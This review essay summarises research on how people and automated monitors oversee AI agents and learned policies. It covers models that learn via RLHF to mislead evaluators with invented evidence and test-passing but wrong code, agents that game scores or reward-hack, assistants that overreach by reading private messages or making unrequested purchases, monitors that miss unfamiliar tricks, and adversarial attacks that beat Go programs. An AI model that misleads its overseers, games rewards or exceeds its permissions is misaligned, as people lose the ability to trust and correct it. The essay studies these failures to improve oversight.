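Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference learning. A reward model predicts which answers people would approve of, so an answer can score higher by looking better without being better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes errors harder for people to spot.

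In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right, enough time to read roughly a fifth of the average story. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students, so they were experienced readers but had no professional skill in the task. In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They knew Python and could write and run their own tests.

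The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a task-specific reward based on earlier judgements of arguments about these stories and the other using a general reward based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors before | Errors after | Wrong answers approved before | Approved after |
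|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People judging the model trained on the task-specific reward did worse than chance, since guessing would have produced errors 50% of the time. The share of wrong answers they caught fell from 59% to 35%. Across the three settings, approval of the model's answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers became hardly any more accurate. The evaluators do not seem to have become careless, since the programmers spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

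The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model received a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easier to find because the code was better organised. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, their wrong answers misled people far less often.

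### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that the training was too unusual to represent ordinary practice. The software cut the stories so short that, by a language model's estimate, 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story. Training could therefore make the arguments more persuasive but do little to make the answers more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

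They then trained a newer model with the full stories and the general reward, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result. The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

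Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said cutting text is common in popular training software, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates people who don't have time to check a long source.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading answers. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so the critique does not overturn the finding that people approved these particular wrong answers more often. They also did not retrain the model in the setting where errors reached 58.5%, though they found that its reward model was not given the story either. They accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. Many domain experts will also recognise the situation described in Wen's defence. For example, a physician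 who rates summaries of patient records without time to open the records can reward only what sounds right.

### Programmers reviewing a coding agent

Wen's evaluators judged finished answers under a short time limit. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python users more control over an agent's work, letting them question the agent, edit its code, run their own examples and hand the work over when they were satisfied. Six participants were beginners, 23 were intermediate and seven were advanced, so the study tested people with some skill in the task, but not specifically working professionals.

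Each participant completed six short tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code violated a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants easily dealt with the visible failures but resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few beginners and advanced programmers, but the results suggest that programming skill helps reviewers more than experience with AI agents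 does.

Feedback seemed to help too. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the increase. Their confidence hardly changed. A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure with a correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people.

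Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to fixing the defect once they had found it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they resolved the defect (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measures oversight by counting clicks and comments could therefore reward people who miss defects.

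Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and watched it while it ran, as well as reviewing the result afterwards. The interviews do not show how many errors each method caught.

### A process that looks reasonable

Since few people will read a full record, designers try to summarise it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested several such summaries for a web-browsing agent in three studies with 12 people each. The participants all worked at a large technology firm and were familiar with agents, but had no special expertise in the tasks' subjects.

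In the first study, people worked with the agent using its ordinary record of steps and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

In the second study, people judged whether finished answers were correct. They saw one of three summaries and could still open the full record.

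| Summary | What it contained | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main steps in order | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | The requirements for a correct answer, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People also took about a third longer with the specification than with the other two summaries. But their explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Several people who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one added that they might have followed a similar process. A plan can be sensible even if the agent carries out one of its steps badly. In the first study, the agent visited the right recipe website but often failed to scroll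 down to the relevant section, and a flowchart of that search would look fine.

The third study combined the specification with the full record. The new screen listed each requirement with a green tick, a question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the evidence. Accuracy was 77% with this screen and 73% with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that this small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either screen, but they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new screen.

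People who caught an error did so faster with the new screen (in 230 seconds on average, down from 271). But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The screen's green ticks may have contributed, because they were based on the agent's own account and appeared even when the record wrongly listed a requirement as met. Such a summary makes the agent's claims easier to read but provides no independent evidence for them.

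Watching the agent live has other drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision on websites designed to manipulate their users, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed quick actions.

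### Rules written in advance

An overseer could instead decide beforehand what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 lay participants in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

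One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the group, including every action that overreached. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Own rules |
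|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that approved every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the second group was not. The rules caused little of the harm, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked.

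The reason these participants approved so much is less clear. They may have felt that their rules had already screened the requests, although Yan did not test this. The people most opposed to some actions had chosen "never" and so did not receive those requests, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this cannot explain why 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people asked to approve every action. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so assignment was not fully random.

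The definition of overreach was strict as well. It included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, though 88% of the first group approved this and many of them may have welcomed the help. The results for private messages are more worrying. In the first group, 35% let the assistant read them, compared with 74% of those in the rules group who were asked. A hospital that lets staff write permission rules for an agent should therefore check how many of the rules determine whether the agent may take an action.

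### How well automated reviewers do

Language models can read long records quickly, so developers use them as monitors. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents a test built from 517 coding trajectories, 249 of them free of hacks. A language model wrote the trajectories, and three software engineers who use coding agents daily at work checked them. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each trajectory separately and 63% when it saw several together. These scores give equal weight to recognising hacked and hack-free trajectories.

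Comparing trajectories probably helps the monitor by showing it examples of normal work, since it did better when more of the other trajectories were honest. A human reviewer might benefit in the same way from seeing several runs, though the study did not test this. Models did worse on hacks that depend on the meaning of the work than on hacks visible in the form of the code, while people did well on both. These results may overstate how well people do relative to models, because the researchers removed trajectories that the engineers had rejected, and rejections were more common for subjective kinds of hack.

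Li and colleagues set a harder task, in which the monitor had to identify the exact commands that were hacks. They scored each record by

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where P is the share of flagged commands that really were hacks and R is the share of hacks that the monitor flagged. If a record contains one hack and the monitor flags it along with two innocent commands, P is 1/3, R is 1 and F₁ is 0.5. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.65. That could still be very useful to an expert, who would rather check three commands than 264. But the model found only 73% of hacked commands on average, and an expert who looks only at flagged commands will never see the rest. Every record in this test contained a hack, so the score does not show how often the monitor would accuse an honest agent.

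Kezendirane tested whether monitors could tell attempts to manipulate the score from honest failures in a task that involved matching orders with delivery records. A small monitor did this poorly. On the same runs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine of 14 manipulation attempts and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. A simple program with two fixed rules did better than either, catching all 14 with one false alarm, because its author already knew which two tricks to look for.

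Kezendirane then scripted a trick that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned. An agent that had finished two of the four orders on its list could add two orders from another batch, complete those, and raise its score from 2/4 to 4/6. Across 30 such runs, Gemini usually described the extra work accurately but never flagged the trick, even when its instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. In the main repeat of this test, the small monitor flagged all 25 runs when given the full record, but its explanations all wrongly stated that the agent had removed orders from the list. A reviewer who checked that explanation against the record would find it false and might dismiss a correct alarm.

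### The expert's part of the review

These results suggest having software search for possible problems and a person who knows the work judge what it finds. Gemini's descriptions of the extra orders would probably have been enough for a warehouse manager to judge them, because a manager knows whether another batch counts towards today's job. Developers could ask the monitor to list everything that affected the score, including actions it classifies as innocent, and let the manager decide which were acceptable. Kezendirane did not try this with people.

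Li and colleagues call the decision about whether a command exploits the score a "scientific judgment about the task". They cite an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers watched agents compete in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Some agents stopped training as soon as they reached the target, or froze parts of the model. METR needed the person who runs the contest to distinguish these fragile gains from legitimate improvements. The reviewer needed to know machine learning only because that was the task. The equivalent reviewer would be a nurse for an agent that writes discharge plans, or a dispatcher for one that writes flight schedules.

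Experts are also needed before the work starts, to say what a good result requires. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had an agent design difficult tests for AI systems. When a human researcher gave the agent a one-sentence instruction, one of the tests it designed was too easy, and its own model scored 84 out of 100. Detailed instructions and a selected list of sources reduced the score to 44. The difference was large, although the experiment compared single runs and the humans were AI researchers working in their own field.

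Many people would struggle to write such detailed instructions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) breaks the task into small multiple-choice questions, which a user can also answer with "don't know" or "don't care". With GPT-5, this method produced website plans that met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. Most of the users were simulated by language models. The method also depends on the questions covering the right things. In the aquarium task, the ticket price depended on whether the family lived in Washington state. The agent assumed they did not, and only two of the twelve participants noticed.

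## Where expert intuition about learned policies goes wrong

The people who overlooked the aquarium agent's assumption about where the family lived had no special knowledge of the task. Specialists also make mistakes, some of them because of their expertise. A rough way to find the source of a mistake is to ask whether a newcomer would make it too. Someone who knows how people play Go may reject a good move because it seems shockingly unconventional. A newcomer could not reject it for that reason, so the mistake comes from expertise. If a camera angle fools everyone who watches, the mistake comes from the display. Students and radiologists both miss rare targets, which suggests that the source is the task.

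| Mistake | Main source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an unfamiliar action for an error | Expertise | Anecdote from one famous game |
| Taking great skill for general soundness | Expertise | Experiments on programs, but not on experts' beliefs |
| Taking one view for the fact | Display | Anecdote, with later experiments on text |
| Missing faults because they are rare | Task | Experiments, some with working radiologists |
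| Trusting a machine as if it were a colleague | Expertise | A concern that observation and interviews suggest but do not test |

Lay participants have also shown affirmation bias when checking rules and assumed that feedback always improves an agent. Nobody has established whether professionals do the same.

### Taking the unfamiliar for an error

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players traditionally considered wise in such a position. One English-language commentator, a professional of the highest rank, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and AlphaGo went on to win. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut,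 Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as exceptionally strong and treats it as an example of knowledge that only the machine had.

The commentators' reaction would have been sensible if a student had played the move. Suppose 20% of a student's moves are bad, and half of the bad moves and 1% of the good ones look strange to a teacher. Then about 93% of the strange moves are bad. Now suppose only 1% of a program's moves are bad, half of those look strange, and so do 5% of its good moves, because some of them are moves people have not tried. Then only about 9% of its strange moves are bad. The teacher may be equally surprised in both cases, but the surprise is good evidence of an error only when the student played the move.

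This reasoning helps only if the expert already knows that the agent is strong. In Go, the expert can find out quickly, because every game has a winner. A sepsis agent has no such record, so a doctor can't tell whether its odd recommendations resemble the student's moves or AlphaGo's. Move 37 is also only one example, and people remember it because it worked. AlphaGo lost the fourth game, in which it played several strange moves that really were mistakes.

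An expert can avoid a hasty verdict by asking what the agent predicts will happen next, because a move that looks pointless by itself may make sense as part of a sequence. An assessor could also ask whether an unfamiliar technique causes any harm before marking it down. Hawk, the rule-based air traffic agent, earned higher marks than Falcon for controlling partly because its technique looked familiar.

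### Taking skill for general soundness

People learn the basics first and keep using them, so a person who can beat Go champions also knows when a large group of stones is in danger. But a learned policy can be far better than any human at ordinary play and still lack something an amateur knows.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, demonstrated this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, entirely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it consult KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. This took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

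The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and trained a second adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring, a danger KataGo did not detect in time. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games. It still lost 95.7% of games when it searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, and 72% when it searched ten million.

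The adversary loses to most amateurs. A Go expert also learned the ring strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently. This does not show that a weak player could do the same, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that the defence is easy to teach to novices.

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences for KataGo. KataGo's developer had added examples of ring positions to its training, and versions trained on them defended well against the original adversary. The researchers also ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The researchers trained further adversaries after each defence.

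| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91%, with a different trick |
| More positions added, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

The third defence was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with another, and ring attacks beat that program too. This suggests that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program trains by playing against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to exploit it. The defences helped somewhat, since the new adversaries won less often against a defended KataGo that searched deeply. But KataGo seems to have learned particular ring shapes instead of the general idea. To a person, the successful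 attacks look much alike and need nearly the same defence.

Ordinary events in hospitals and airports can produce situations that training left out, even though no opponent there is searching for the agent's weaknesses. The agent may never meet a situation that exposes one, but its developers cannot assume this, because its average performance does not reveal such situations in advance.

Watching more ordinary games would not have exposed the fault, since good players rarely create such rings. When one does appear, a competent Go player can see the blunder immediately. So it makes sense for developers to train adversaries that search for failures, and for experts to judge what the adversaries find.

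### Taking one view for the fact

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by preference learning, with people choosing between short video clips. OpenAI reported that one robot hand, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to place itself between the camera and the object instead. It only appeared to be grasping the object, but the people judging the clips approved.

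Simple geometry explains how this could happen. A camera shows an object at a screen position proportional to

$$u=\frac{x}{z}$$

where x is the object's distance to the side of the camera's line of sight and z is its distance from the camera. An object 10 cm to the side and 100 cm away appears at the same place as a hand 5 cm to the side and 50 cm away. The hand seems to touch the object although half a metre separates them. If a real grasp and a false one look identical, people will choose each equally often, and the program will learn to give both the same reward. The agent then has no reason to learn the real grasp, which is harder.

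Even a surgeon or factory worker with years of experience handling objects would have had difficulty judging depth in OpenAI's image of the robot hand, because the image did not contain the necessary information. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A second camera or a sensor in the fingers would also work. This case is an anecdote from development, with no measurement of how often people were fooled.

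Later research found a similar problem with text. In a disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, people had time to read only a fraction of each story, and they accepted more wrong answers after the model had trained on human approval. Like the people watching the robot hand, they saw only part of what they needed to judge the work.

More information helps only if the agent does not control it. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, for example, only repeated the web agent's account. A touch sensor would be better evidence of a grasp than the robot's own report. Developers also have to choose the evidence before training, since an agent trained on what people can see may learn to exploit what they can't see.

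### Missing faults because they are rare

An overseer can have all the necessary information and still miss a fault. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this with breast-imaging radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work, where 14 radiologists read them without knowing which cases were part of the study. Even with the additions, only about 1% of the mammograms screened there showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half of the cases had cancer.

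| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. The radiologists needed more evidence to flag a case in the clinic, where their signal detection criterion was 0.2, compared with about −0.3 in the laboratory. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (about 1.4, compared with 1.8), although the difference is uncertain with so few cases.

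The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect anyone's treatment. Evans and colleagues argue that this cannot easily explain the result, because doctors should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real. Laboratory experiments that change only the frequency of targets, such as a baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, also support frequency as the explanation.

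This is partly because people stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that in more than a third of radiologists' misses, their eyes never rested on the area around the cancer. Telling people to be careful may therefore not be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that one research team tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It added short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback on whether answers were correct, but it also increased false alarms.

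An airline or hospital could run such a session before each shift, using recorded failures of its agent. Nobody seems to have tested this with learned policies. Monitoring an agent also differs from reading an image, because a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, while an agent's dangerous instruction may matter for only a minute. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes visual search from vigilance, which means watching for brief signals. In both tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

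Automated aids can add to the problem. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an experiment in which people with an imperfect aid did worse than people without one, and an estimate that aids may become harmful when their reliability falls below about 70–75%. People may still rely on such an aid to save effort for other tasks. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes following a wrong recommendation from an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the automation gives no alert. An overseer who expects an alert for every problem may stop looking for those the agent has not detected.

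### A limited budget of alarms

If people cannot watch continuously, an agent could call them when it needs help. Organisers led by the French electricity grid operator RTE tested this idea in a 2021 competition (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*). Agents ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks while an opponent disconnected power lines. When an agent predicted trouble, it could send an alarm naming which of three areas would be affected.

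The competition limited alarms by giving each agent a budget α, meant to represent the operator's attention. At each five-minute step it changed by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\alpha_t-1 & \text{after an alarm}\\[2pt] \min\left(3,\ \alpha_t+\dfrac{1.5}{288}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, then had to wait about 16 hours for each further one. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. A later one would leave too little time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. For an alarm L minutes ahead, the published results fit the score

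$$S=100\left(1-\left(\frac{L-35}{25}\right)^2\right)F$$

where F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and about 0.67 if not. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its own results match the squared version.) An agent that avoided a blackout scored 100, and one that suffered a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. This alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the rest measured how well the agent ran the grid.

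The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four. Judging from the scores, only one of these nine alarms named the right area. An operator who trusted the other eight would have had a useful warning but might have started looking in the wrong area.

The winner also sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the competition, compared with only eight blackouts. Some of these alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then escaped. But an operator would have learned that most alarms came to nothing, and people who learn this tend to miss the important ones.

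Marot and colleagues found that an alarm rule can work worse with a better agent. Their simple rule sent an alarm when one power line was disconnected and another was overloaded. With an agent that did nothing, the rule gave successful alarms in 14 of 24 tests. With an agent that took sensible corrective actions, it succeeded in only 10. The rule used its limited alarms on overloads that the agent was about to fix, and the agent's remaining failures were harder to predict. An improved rule that tested what would happen if another line failed succeeded in 21 tests with the first agent and 13 with the second.

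An agent that looks ahead may give better warnings. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that the third-placed team's agent chose its actions by searching through possible future ones, and that the same search identified critical situations early. The team's alarm score was slightly below the runner-up's, so looking ahead was not enough to guarantee the best warnings.

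No human operators took part in the competition. In the budget, attention falls by a fixed amount with each alarm and recovers at a steady rate, whether or not the alarm was useful. Real operators probably mind a useful alarm less than a false one. The competition therefore tested whether agents can ration their alarms, but not whether people respond well to them.

### Trusting a machine as a colleague

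Air traffic controllers already decide every day how far to trust their tools and one another. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and interviewed 12 of them. One tool the controllers use warns of possible conflicts between aircraft. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts it flagged for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that controllers had to get good at weeding these out. Another called the tool 90% "spot on" but had learned to "just watch this and not fully trust it" in certain situations.

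These controllers have learned where the tool fails, partly from their own experience and partly from colleagues, and they don't trust or distrust it as a whole. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter and Rouncefield add that controllers understand how their tools work, compare one tool with another, and learn in training never to rely solely on tools when making a decision.

Trust between controllers works differently. A controller who knows a colleague's style may use shortcuts and leave some intentions unstated. With a newly qualified colleague, the same controller is more formal and cautious, but can still assume basic competence because both have passed the same training and assessment.

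Giving a learned agent this kind of trust would be a mistake. A qualified controller who handles busy traffic well can almost certainly handle a simple conflict, but an agent that passes the same exam may not be able to. Developers can also replace an agent's policy overnight, whereas a colleague changes little from week to week. Neither study included an agent, so neither observed controllers making this mistake. The risk follows from how controllers work now, though their careful treatment of existing tools suggests they might avoid it.

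Supervising an agent could also weaken the skills a controller's judgement depends on. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles, keeping some hands-on work, and training controllers in the agent's methods and limits.

Pilots in a Canadian test programme made a mistake closer to the opposite. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined about 200 hours of tests of a small aeroplane whose autopilot could taxi, take off, fly and land. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed recordings and estimated how much they had trusted the autopilot at each moment, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. They took over when their trust fell below that level.

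Taxiing carried little risk, but a pilot sometimes took over because the autopilot accelerated and braked more gently than a person would, even though the engineers thought it was working as designed. Just after take-off, any sudden downward movement of the nose made pilots distrust the autopilot, even when the movement was safe. In tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft, pilots accepted larger movements when they were flying themselves, although they knew the autopilot had finer control. Their trust grew during cruising flight, when the autopilot always flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot. Wang and colleagues think experience with ordinary autopilots had probably raised the pilots' trust before they first used this one.

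This is a case study, not an experiment. The participants estimated their trust afterwards, several of the researchers work for the company that makes the autopilot, and the paper does not describe the autopilot as a learned policy. Still, it suggests that pilots can judge a machine by how people or older machines fly, even when neither is a reliable guide. It would be useful to tell pilots in advance which unusual movements are normal and which signal a fault. Otherwise, as they get used to the harmless movements, they may also start to ignore the dangerous ones.

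### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Experts can revise their intuitions if they see enough good examples. Schut and colleagues tried to teach four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

They began by looking for patterns in the program's neural network. At each position, the network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered, and looked for a simple set of weights v that gave the preferred line a higher total at every step:

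$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the worse one. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values leaves most of them at zero, which keeps the pattern simple. The researchers called each pattern a concept and kept only those that helped an earlier version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because they were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones.

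In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn exposes Black's king, so the extra bishop move is useful even though it looks wasted. White can then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game.

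Each grandmaster attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but it must be at least 0.3 if the scores are whole numbers that rose and fell in this way. The larger error would weaken the evidence, but the improvement would still be unlikely to result from chance alone.

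The study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that the new puzzles were easier or that the grandmasters simply learned to look for surprising moves. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities and call their work a proof of concept. Even after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters found the ideas difficult and described one as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a larger scale. It analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the fate of each part of the board depended on the others. Like strong programs, modern professionals leave more of these connected situations unresolved than earlier players did. The increase was fastest after AlphaGo's victory, but it began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo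 cannot be the whole explanation. Professionals still make more errors as these situations build up, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

Both groups learned from programs that were undoubtedly strong. Matching the agent's choices is a good measure of learning only in that case, because an expert who studies a flawed agent can come to see its flaws as natural. A Go player who adopted KataGo's judgement of ring-shaped groups would learn to overlook the same danger that KataGo does. Doctors who train with a treatment agent would therefore need a mix of examples, some where independent evidence supports the agent's unusual choices and some where the agent was wrong.
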